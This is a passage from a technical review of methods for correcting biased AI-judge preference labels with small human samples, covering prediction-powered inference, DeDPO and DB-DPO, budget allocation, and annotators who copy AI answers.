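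RLTHF also shares a weakness with other methods that use a reward model to find bad labels. If the judge nearly always chooses the white dress, the few labels in which it correctly chose the red one will stand out, and the method might reverse them automatically. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the most trusted labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. On HH-RLHF that is at most about 160 pairs, which is enough to detect errors across the whole task but probably too few to detect errors confined to one kind of prompt.

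### Selection for image preferences

Little published work applies this kind of selection to image preferences, and no method appears to divide image pairs between people and an AI judge as HyPER does for text. The closest example is a photo-cropping study, *CropReward*, for which Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 photographs, each with 14 crops from different models. Comparing the 15 versions of each photograph with one another gave 106,995 pairs.

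Five AI judges first voted on each pair, choosing either version or calling them equal. Their votes determined how many people would label it:

| Votes of the five AI judges | People assigned |
|---|---|
| All five agree | 2 |
| Four agree, or three agree and the others split | 4 |
| Three against two, or two against two with one left over | 6 |

The annotators didn't see the AI votes. If they disagreed, another person reviewed the pair, and the majority decided the final label.

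This design handles shared errors better than sending people only the disputed pairs, because two people still check every unanimous verdict. It also requires far more human labels, about 214,000 even at the minimum of two people per pair. Sheng and colleagues tested the reward model trained on these labels but did not compare this allocation with assigning the same number of people to every pair.

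*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses active selection to choose informative questions about what one user wants in a picture, whereas a reward model usually needs labels that represent many people.

### Dividing the budget

Having people label the hard cases uncovers more of the judge's errors, but it makes the judge look less accurate than it is. In the wedding example, the judge is wrong on about 17% of all pairs and on 45% of the least certain ones. A developer who estimated accuracy from the uncertain pairs would get 55% instead of 83%. A random sample gives the right figure, but most of its labels are spent on pairs the judge already got right.

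With 3,000 human labels, one reasonable split would be:

- **800 for a random audit.** Two people label each of 400 pairs, and the developer keeps those pairs out of training.
- **700 for confident errors that the audit finds.** In the wedding example, the audit would include about 20 dress pairs, with the judge wrong on 16. The developer could then have people label the other 480.
- **1,500 for hard cases.** The developer chooses these by uncertainty, disagreement or a router.

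The audit should come first because its results determine where the second group of labels goes. The audit's size depends on how precisely the developer wants to measure the bias, so a batch ten times larger doesn't need an audit ten times larger. A developer with a smaller budget should therefore cut labels for the hard cases before shrinking the audit.

The developer can also select pairs at random, with a higher chance for uncertain ones, instead of using a strict cut-off. For example, the developer could send people 30% of the uncertain pairs and 3% of the confident ones. Because every pair then has a known chance of selection, the developer can later weight the labels to represent the whole batch. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related question of how to divide a fixed budget between correct answers and pairwise preferences. Its method learns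 the split while still producing a statistically efficient estimate.

### When annotators use AI themselves

All of these methods assume that a human label comes from a person. If paid annotators copy an AI model that shares the judge's bias, the audit will make the judge look better than it is. Take the judge from the earlier audit of 400 pairs, with its 75% agreement and 18-point gap on saturation. If a share $a$ of the human labels are copies of the judge's own, the audit will find

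$$\text{agreement} = a + 0.75\,(1-a), \qquad \text{gap} = 18\,(1-a).$$

With 1% copies, agreement is 75.3% and the gap is 17.8 points, so the audit's results hardly change. With 30% copies, agreement rises to 82.5% and the gap falls to 12.6 points.

The best current estimate is close to the lower figure. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of the submissions (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 1.3%), with no detectable increase over that period. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the category that includes preference labels.

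The estimate could be too low because it covers only ChatGPT, and three-quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. It could also be too high because all 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of Prolific workers in a separate survey. The estimate averages over many kinds of study, and the rate can be much higher for particular tasks. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 2025 and found that about 9% of participants had help with written answers from AI or another outside source.

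The platform also matters. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that looked for surveys completed entirely by software. The study flagged fewer than 1% of responses from 12 providers but about 16% of those from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that the researchers suspected they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots.

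Contractors who label data for AI companies may behave differently from survey participants. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed contractors who said that companies had dismissed people for using AI to do this work. The interviews don't show how common this is. Another contractor admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst, which would also make human labels unreliable as a reference.

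Copying is hard to spot in a preference label. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers. The most common warning signs were unusually fast work and an AI-like style, but a click on image A has no style to check. Payment decisions also rarely screen out AI-assisted work. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and where the instructions had banned AI.

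Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test for copied AI answers that works on choices. The developer has an AI model label the pairs, then checks whether two annotators agree in ways that the AI's answers can't explain. Suppose that, among the pairs where the AI chose the vivid image, two honest annotators each choose it 70% of the time and agree with each other on 80% of the pairs. When the developer compares their answers on two different pairs, they agree only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). The score is the difference, 0.22. An annotator who copies the AI always chooses the vivid image and so matches an honest colleague 70% of the time in both comparisons, for a score of 0.

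The method works best if the developer uses the same AI model that annotators copy from. The researchers tested it with simulated cheats, and it can miss people who combine their own judgement with the AI's in more complicated ways. A low score may also come from random clicking, or from an honest person who happens to agree with the AI, so it is a reason to check an annotator's work more closely but doesn't prove copying.

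Checking annotators individually makes sense because a few of them produce most of the assisted submissions. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5% of workers produced 64% of these submissions, and excluding those workers cut the overall rate from 1.0% to 0.4%.

AI help can improve labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a text project, annotators working without AI tools matched a set of trusted human labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. With AI tools and retrieved examples, they matched 93% and 84%. A developer might therefore allow such tools for training labels but should ban them in the audit, where the annotators' judgements need to be independent of any AI.

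Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered a trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, that should provide more direct evidence on labelling. They plan to recruit about 4,000 people for tasks that include data labelling, and to test whether higher pay, technical barriers and penalties reduce AI use. The trial is due to end on 31 December 2026.

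## Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

The simplest way to combine human labels with AI labels is naive mixing, which pools them and treats them as equally accurate. It fails because the AI labels usually far outnumber the human ones, so their bias dominates the pool. A better method uses the human labels to measure the AI judge's error and then subtracts it.

### Why pooling fails

Suppose a batch has 10,000 pairs, each with one photorealistic image and one painterly image. People prefer the photorealistic image in 60% of pairs and the AI judge picks it in 40%, a mismatch like the one Pham and colleagues saw in Qwen2.5-VL's labels. The developer has AI labels for every pair and human labels for a random 400. Pooling uses the human label where there is one and the AI label everywhere else:

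$$\frac{400 \times 0.60 + 9{,}600 \times 0.40}{10{,}000} = 40.8\%.$$

The human labels have moved the figure by less than one of the 20 points needed. Giving them more weight helps only partly. If each human label counted 24 times, the two sources would have equal weight and the result would be 50%.

The 400 pairs are more useful for measuring the judge's bias. They have labels from both people and the judge, and people choose the photorealistic image 20 percentage points more often than the judge does (ignoring sampling error). Adding those 20 points to the judge's 40% for the whole batch gives an estimate of 60%.

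A reward model would learn the same difference. If it could detect only photorealism, the Bradley–Terry model would add $\ln(0.408/0.592) = -0.37$ to the reward for photorealistic images under the pooled labels and $\ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41$ under the corrected figure, so the pooled labels would penalise the style that people prefer.

### An old idea from survey sampling

Survey statisticians have long faced a similar problem. They may have a rough record for everyone in a population, such as an administrative file, but can afford accurate interviews with only a few people. Write $\hat Y$ for the cheap value (here the AI label) and $Y$ for the accurate one (the human label). A bar marks an average, taken either over the whole batch or over a random sample of $n$ pairs. The corrected average is

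$$\hat\theta = \bar{\hat Y}_{\text{batch}} + \big(\bar Y_{\text{sample}} - \bar{\hat Y}_{\text{sample}}\big).$$

Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published this "difference estimator" in 1976. Machine-learning researchers introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023, and *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two are algebraically identical. The formula doesn't require accurate AI labels, because the judge's average error in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of its average error in the batch.

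The survey literature also includes a warning about subgroups that is easy to miss in the newer version. Suppose half the pairs show portraits, where the judge underrates photorealism by 30 points, and half show landscapes, where it does so by 10. Adding 20 points everywhere gives the right overall figure but leaves portraits 10 points too low and landscapes 10 points too high. Any comparison between them is then off by 20 points, and collecting more human labels doesn't help. Mozer recommends measuring and correcting the error separately in each group.

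### The price in variance

The correction removes bias but adds noise, because the developer has to estimate the judge's error from 400 pairs. For each of those pairs, $Y - \hat Y$ is 0 if the person and the judge agree, 1 if only the person picks the photorealistic image and −1 if only the judge does. If they disagree on a share $d$ of pairs and the average gap is 0.2, the variance of this difference is $d - 0.2^2$. The standard error of the corrected figure is therefore about

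$$\sqrt{\frac{d - 0.04}{400}}, \qquad \text{against} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{400}} = 0.0245$$

for the 400 human labels alone. At 30% disagreement, the correction gives 0.0255, so the developer would do slightly better to throw the AI labels away. At 22% it gives 0.0212, which is a real improvement. The break-even point is 28%. (All these figures would be about 2% lower after allowing for the sample being 4% of the batch.)

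A judge that disagrees with people on 30% of pairs still carries information, so it makes sense to use its labels less rather than drop them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar{\hat Y}_{\text{batch}} - \bar{\hat Y}_{\text{sample}}\big).$$

This starts from the human average and adjusts for luck in the draw. If the judge picks photorealism more often in the batch than in the sample, the sample probably contains too few pairs where photorealism wins, so the estimate goes up. The bracket averages zero over random samples, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. A weight of 0 ignores the AI labels and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. For a large batch, the variance is lowest at

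$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y, \hat Y)}{\text{Var}(\hat Y)}.$$

In the example, that is 0.46 at 30% disagreement and 0.63 at 22%.

| Method | Standard error, 30% disagreement | Standard error, 22% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human labels alone | 0.0245 | 0.0245 |
| Full correction ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.0255 | 0.0212 |
| Best weight | 0.0218 | 0.0191 |

With the best weight, the AI labels always help, but each adds much less precision than a human label. To reach the same precision with human labels alone, the developer would need about 506 of them at 30% disagreement and 656 at 22%. The AI labels for the other 9,600 pairs therefore add as much precision as roughly 106 extra human labels at 30% disagreement and 256 at 22%.

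The developer also has to estimate the weight from the human sample, and that estimate can be inaccurate when the sample is tiny. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed data, the tuned method beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the two kinds of label exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is 0.05 for $n = 400$ human labels and 0.24 for $n = 20$.

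More AI labels can't push the error below a floor set by the number of human labels. *ABC-Align* proves this for the gradients used in training, and proposes letting a little of the judge's bias back in when that would reduce the total error. If the judge's bias is $B$ and the floor on the variance is $S/n$, the best share of the bias to remove is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}.$$

In the photorealism example at 30% disagreement, $S$ is about 0.19. The method should then remove 99% of a 20-point bias but only 17% of a 1-point bias, because the noise from fully correcting the smaller bias would do more harm than the bias does. The method estimates these quantities during training, since nobody knows $B$ in advance. A developer worried about a particular bias, such as one against women or a racial group, might still prefer the noisier estimate to one with a small error in a known direction.

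### DeDPO corrects the training loss

A generator learns from thousands of features at once, so correcting one average isn't enough. PPI extends to anything a developer finds by minimising a loss, and Pham and colleagues' method, DeDPO, applies the idea to DPO for image generators. It treats DPO as a classification problem. For a prompt and two images, let $G_\theta$ be the probability that image 1 wins according to the generator's implied rewards, $z$ the human label (1 if image 1 wins, 0 if it loses) and $\hat g$ the AI label. Let $\ell$ be the usual loss, the negative log-probability of the label. With $n_l$ human-labelled pairs and $n_u$ others, DeDPO minimises

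$$L(\theta) = \underset{\text{all } n_l + n_u \text{ pairs}}{\text{mean}}\ \ell(G_\theta, \hat g) \;+\; \underset{n_l \text{ human-labelled pairs}}{\text{mean}}\big[\ell(G_\theta, z) - \ell(G_\theta, \hat g)\big].$$

The first term is the average loss on AI labels for all pairs, including those that people also labelled. The second term adds the average loss on human labels for the human-labelled pairs and subtracts the average loss on AI labels for those same pairs. If the developer chose those pairs at random, the two AI averages are equal in expectation, so they cancel and leave the loss that human labels for all pairs would have given.

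This holds for every setting of $\theta$, so the correction covers whatever features the generator can learn, without anyone listing them. That is an advantage over methods that remove a known bias such as length or saturation. But the result holds only on average over many random samples. If a feature appears in 1% of 1,250 human-labelled pairs, only about a dozen labels determine its correction.

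Pham and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the trained model approaches the best achievable one as the data grows, even if the judge stays biased. The part of the error that comes from the judge is multiplied by the error in the estimated probability that a pair gets a human label. If the developer set that probability, they know it exactly, so the product is zero. Statisticians call this kind of method doubly robust because it works if either the AI labels or the labelling probabilities are accurate.

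### Targets below zero

The three loss terms can be combined into one, because $\ell$ is linear in the label. DeDPO is then equivalent to ordinary training in which each human-labelled pair has the target

$$\hat w = \hat g + \frac{n_l + n_u}{n_l}\,(z - \hat g)$$

and every other pair keeps its AI label. With a quarter of the pairs human-labelled, the multiplier is 4. If the AI label is 0.8 and the person chose the other image, the target is $0.8 + 4(0 - 0.8) = -2.4$. If the person agreed with the judge, it is $0.8 + 4(1 - 0.8) = 1.6$.

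These targets have the correct average, even though they aren't probabilities. Suppose the judge gives 0.8 to many similar pairs on which people are evenly split. The human-labelled quarter has an average target of −0.4 and the rest have a target of 0.8, so the overall average is $0.25 \times (-0.4) + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.5$, which matches the average human label.

A target below zero does change how training behaves. If $a$ is the generator's log-odds that image 1 wins, the loss and its slope are

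$$\ell = \log(1 + e^a) - \hat w\,a, \qquad \frac{d\ell}{da} = \sigma(a) - \hat w.$$

With an ordinary label of 0, the slope is $\sigma(a)$, which approaches zero as the generator's confidence that image 1 loses increases. With a target of −2.4, the slope stays between 2.4 and 3.4, so training keeps pushing $a$ down and the loss on that pair has no minimum. A target of 1.6 likewise keeps pushing $a$ up. A generator that could memorise individual pairs could therefore drive its total loss towards minus infinity. However, similar pairs share parameters, so training on the AI-labelled pairs counteracts this.

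The convergence proof avoids the problem by assuming that the log-odds stay within fixed bounds. In the experiments, Pham and colleagues fill half of every training batch with human-labelled pairs, whatever share of the data those pairs make up. This reduces the multiplier from 4 to 2 and the target in the example from −2.4 to −0.8. The total correction is unchanged because human-labelled pairs now come up more often. Pham and colleagues say they do this so that every update includes some human correction, but the milder targets also make each update less extreme.

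A target of −0.8 still has no minimum, so the rest of the training setup matters. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, training lasted 1,000 steps, with 128 pairs per step and a very low learning rate. Each of 1,250 human-labelled pairs would have appeared about 51 times. The researchers added new random noise to the images each time, which should make the pairs harder to memorise.

### How well DeDPO works

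The main experiments used two sets of 5,000 pairs, one from Pick-a-Pic v2 and one from HPD v2. In each set, a random 1,250 pairs had human labels, and the other 3,750 had labels from Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows the results for Pick-a-Pic. The scores come from PickScore and the newer reward model HPSv3, and are averages of 15 runs over 1,632 test prompts.

| Training labels | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, HPSv3 | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv3 |
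|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 4.99 | 22.57 | 6.53 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, pooled | 21.71 | 5.07 | 22.61 | 6.71 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, DeDPO | 21.91 | 5.19 | 22.83 | 6.99 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 5.15 | 22.84 | 7.01 |

On these scores, DeDPO matched full human supervision with a quarter of the human labels. Pooling improved scores little over the 1,250 human labels alone, and it slightly lowered the PickScore for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

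DeDPO's results were weaker on other measures. Measured by how often each method's image had the highest ImageReward score for a prompt, DeDPO closed 91% of the gap between pooling and full human supervision for SDXL, but only 39% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. On HPD v2, where Qwen agreed with people on about 93% of pairs rather than 83%, DeDPO's PickScore lead over pooling was only 0.02–0.03. There was also little room for improvement, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the same PickScore with 1,250 human labels as with 5,000.

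The researchers had also used PickScore to select the training pairs, so they repeated the test on 5,000 random pairs from Pick-a-Pic. DeDPO's PickScore lead over pooling fell from 0.20 to 0.06 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.06 to 0.01 for PixArt-Σ, a generator with a different architecture. The share of prompts on which DeDPO had the top ImageReward score was still 5.5 to 6.4 percentage points higher than the share for pooling.

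Human raters saw a modest benefit. About 20 people compared roughly 800 pairs of images without knowing which model had made each image. The figures exclude ties, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Judged on | DeDPO beats pooling | 5,000 human labels beat DeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 57.3% (53.7–60.8) | 53.7% (49.4–57.8) |
| Overall preference | 54.1% (50.4–57.7) | 54.0% (50.1–57.9) |
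| Prompt-following | 53.4% (49.0–57.8) | 51.0% (44.3–57.5) |

DeDPO is better than pooling and probably a little worse than full human supervision.

Pham and colleagues then tried different labellers with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the Pick-a-Pic pairs. CLIP's labels agreed with people only 50% of the time, yet DeDPO did nearly as well with them as with Qwen's. Random errors were more harmful. When random flips reduced the labels' accuracy to 50%, DeDPO scored 21.65, ahead of pooling's 21.56 but behind the 21.76 from the 1,250 human labels alone. This fits the variance calculation, because a consistent error can be measured on a sample and subtracted, while random errors only make the measurement noisier. DeDPO always applies the full correction and has no equivalent of $\lambda$ to reduce the weight of useless labels, and the researchers don't claim that it can never do harm.

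Adding AI-labelled pairs beyond the first 3,750 helped little. With the human labels fixed at 1,250, DeDPO improved slightly up to 38,800 AI-labelled pairs but was worse at 98,800, while pooling peaked at 8,800. Some of the decline came from the quality of the pairs. The researchers added the clearest pairs first, and training on human labels alone also got worse as lower-quality pairs were added.

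### When human and AI labels cover different outputs

DeDPO assumes that the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the same batch. Developers' human labels often come from elsewhere, such as an old public dataset of answers from other models, and the judge may make different mistakes on those answers.

Suppose a text judge overrates answers with lists by 30 points when only one answer in a pair has a list, and makes no other systematic error. Such pairs make up 60% of the new AI-labelled batch but only 20% of the old human-labelled set. The judge's average error is therefore 18 points in the batch and 6 points in the human set, so a correction based on the human set would remove only a third of the batch's error. The developer can fix this by giving each of these pairs in the human set a weight of 3 (60/20) and every other pair a weight of 0.5 (40/80). The measured error is then $0.2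 \times 3 \times 30 = 18$ points, but 400 human labels weighted this way give only about as much precision as 200 unweighted ones.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build this reweighting into DPO for language models. Their method, DB-DPO, minimises

$$\underset{\text{AI-labelled pairs}}{\text{mean}} \ell(\pi; \hat z) - \underset{\text{human-labelled pairs}}{\text{mean}}\, w\,\big[\ell(\pi; \hat z) - \ell(\pi; z)\big], \qquad w = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{p_{\text{hum}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{p_{\text{hum}}(y_2 \mid x)},$$

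where $p_{\text{AI}}$ and $p_{\text{hum}}$ are the chances that the models behind the two datasets would write a given answer. When those chances are unknown, a classifier that learns to tell the two datasets apart can estimate the ratio.

The guarantees depend on several assumptions. Both datasets need the same mix of prompts. Every kind of answer in the AI-labelled set must have some chance of appearing in the human-labelled set, since no weight can make up for a missing kind. The weights must not be too extreme, and the developer must estimate them on separate data. Human preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under these conditions, errors in the weights matter less when the judge seldom disagrees with people, because there is less to correct.

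The second method, DIPO, drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. It trains the policy to maximise the chance that people would prefer its answer to one from the starting model, minus a penalty for moving away from that model. At each step the policy generates new answers, the AI judge estimates how often they win, and the human-labelled pairs correct this estimate, with weights recalculated for the current policy. A variant called DIPO+ adds an estimate of the win rate based on human labels alone.

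Xia and colleagues tested both methods on film-review completion, summaries and chat. They deliberately biased each AI judge towards the first answer, longer summaries or answers to which it assigned a higher probability. The biased judges agreed with the target labels on 63–67% of pairs. Target labels made up 20% of the data. The win rates below are against the starting model for reviews and against answers from the datasets for summaries and chat. IPO is the uncorrected version of DIPO.

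| Method | Reviews | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pooled labels | 83.1% | 71.8% | 57.0% |
| DB-DPO | 86.8% | 74.6% | 59.7% |
| DPO, target labels only | 89.9% | 81.6% | 64.5% |
| IPO, pooled labels | 70.2% | 65.6% | 58.8% |
| DIPO | 73.5% | 69.8% | 60.6% |
| DIPO+ | 86.8% | 75.8% | 62.7% |
| IPO, target labels only | 89.5% | 78.3% | 63.6% |

DB-DPO closed 55% of the gap between pooled and full target labels for reviews, 29% for summaries and 35% for chat. The chat result could be due to chance, because each win rate there has a margin of error of about 1.9 points. None of the margins of error cover variation between training runs. DIPO+ looks much better than DIPO, but its extra term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the starting model, so some of the gain may come from the weaker penalty.

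In these comparisons, models supplied the target labels in place of people. A sentiment model labelled the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the summaries and chat. The same models also graded the results. The experiments therefore show that the correction can recover the preferences of a chosen labeller, as the theory predicts, but not that people would like the results. When a different model, GPT-6 Luna, graded the summaries, DB-DPO still beat pooling (74.1% against 71.9%), but DIPO did slightly worse than its baseline (67.0% against 67.7%).

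Most of DB-DPO's benefit on summaries came from the correction rather than the estimated weights. DB-DPO won 74.6% of comparisons with estimated weights and 74.0% with every weight set to 1, while pooling won 71.8%. DB-DPO also beat pooling when only 5% of the labels were target labels, by 69.5% to 67.1%.

### Where the correction breaks down

**The sample isn't random.** If the developer uses all 400 human labels on the pairs where the judge was least certain, and the judge's gap on photorealism there is only 5 points, the corrected figure would be 45% instead of 60%. Weighting by known chances of selection, as described in the previous section, avoids this, but the weights can become large. A pair the judge was confident about, with a 3% chance of selection, has a multiplier of 33, so an AI label of 0.8 that a person contradicts would get a DeDPO target of about −26.

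Weights can't help if the chance that a label is missing depends on what the label would have been, for example if annotators skip pairs in which they dislike the image they would have to choose. Song and colleagues show that every method then gives biased results, including using the human labels alone.

The two sets of AI labels also have to come from the same judge. Mozer points out that companies often update their models without notice. If an old version labelled the human-labelled sample and a new one labelled the rest, the correction measures the old version's errors but is applied to the new version's labels.

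**The judge learned from the same human labels.** A judge trained on the 400 human labels might reproduce them perfectly. The measured gap would then be zero, and the correction would leave the judge's 40% unchanged even if its error on other pairs were still 20 points. DeDPO showed this effect when the generator being trained supplied the missing labels itself. The correction raised the PickScore by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 when Qwen supplied the labels.

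Cross-fitting avoids this without wasting labels. The developer splits the 400 pairs into five groups, tunes the judge on four and measures its error on the fifth, then repeats the process until each group has served as the test. Each round therefore measures error only on pairs that the judge hadn't seen during that round's tuning.

**The human labels are biased.** The correction moves the AI labels towards those of the people in the sample. If those annotators like photorealism 60% of the time but the generator's intended users like it 50% of the time, a perfect correction still gives 60%. More labels from the same annotators would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 10 points too high. Random mistakes by annotators also matter more here than in ordinary training. In the earlier example, a careless click that contradicts the judge gets a target of −2.4 instead of 0. Such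 errors cancel out over many labels, but the developer may have only a few hundred, so it may be worth having several people label each pair.

**The generator changes during training.** DeDPO and DB-DPO estimate the judge's error on a fixed set of outputs. Training moves the generator towards sharper, more photorealistic images, which may be unlike any in that set, and the judge may err differently on them. The same problem applies to a corrected reward model that scores new images throughout training.

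DIPO recalculates its weights as the policy changes, but for long outputs these can grow very quickly. If a new policy makes each word of a 200-word answer 5% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more probable ($1.05^{200}$). The experiments therefore limited each weight to between 0.8 and 1.25. In the earlier example, those limits would reduce the weight from 3 to 1.25 and the measured error from 18 points to 7.5. Limits this tight keep training steady but ignore most of the change in the policy. Wider limits, from 0.7 to 1.43, lowered the win rates on summaries. The weights are also hard to calculate for image generators, because computing the exact probability of an image from a diffusion model is impractical.

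Collecting new human labels as training proceeds is more reliable. After each round, the developer can generate new pairs with the current policy, have the judge label them all, and ask people to label a random sample of a few hundred. With 400 human labels and 30% disagreement between the judge and the human labelers, the best-weighted estimate for a single feature would have a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points in each round.
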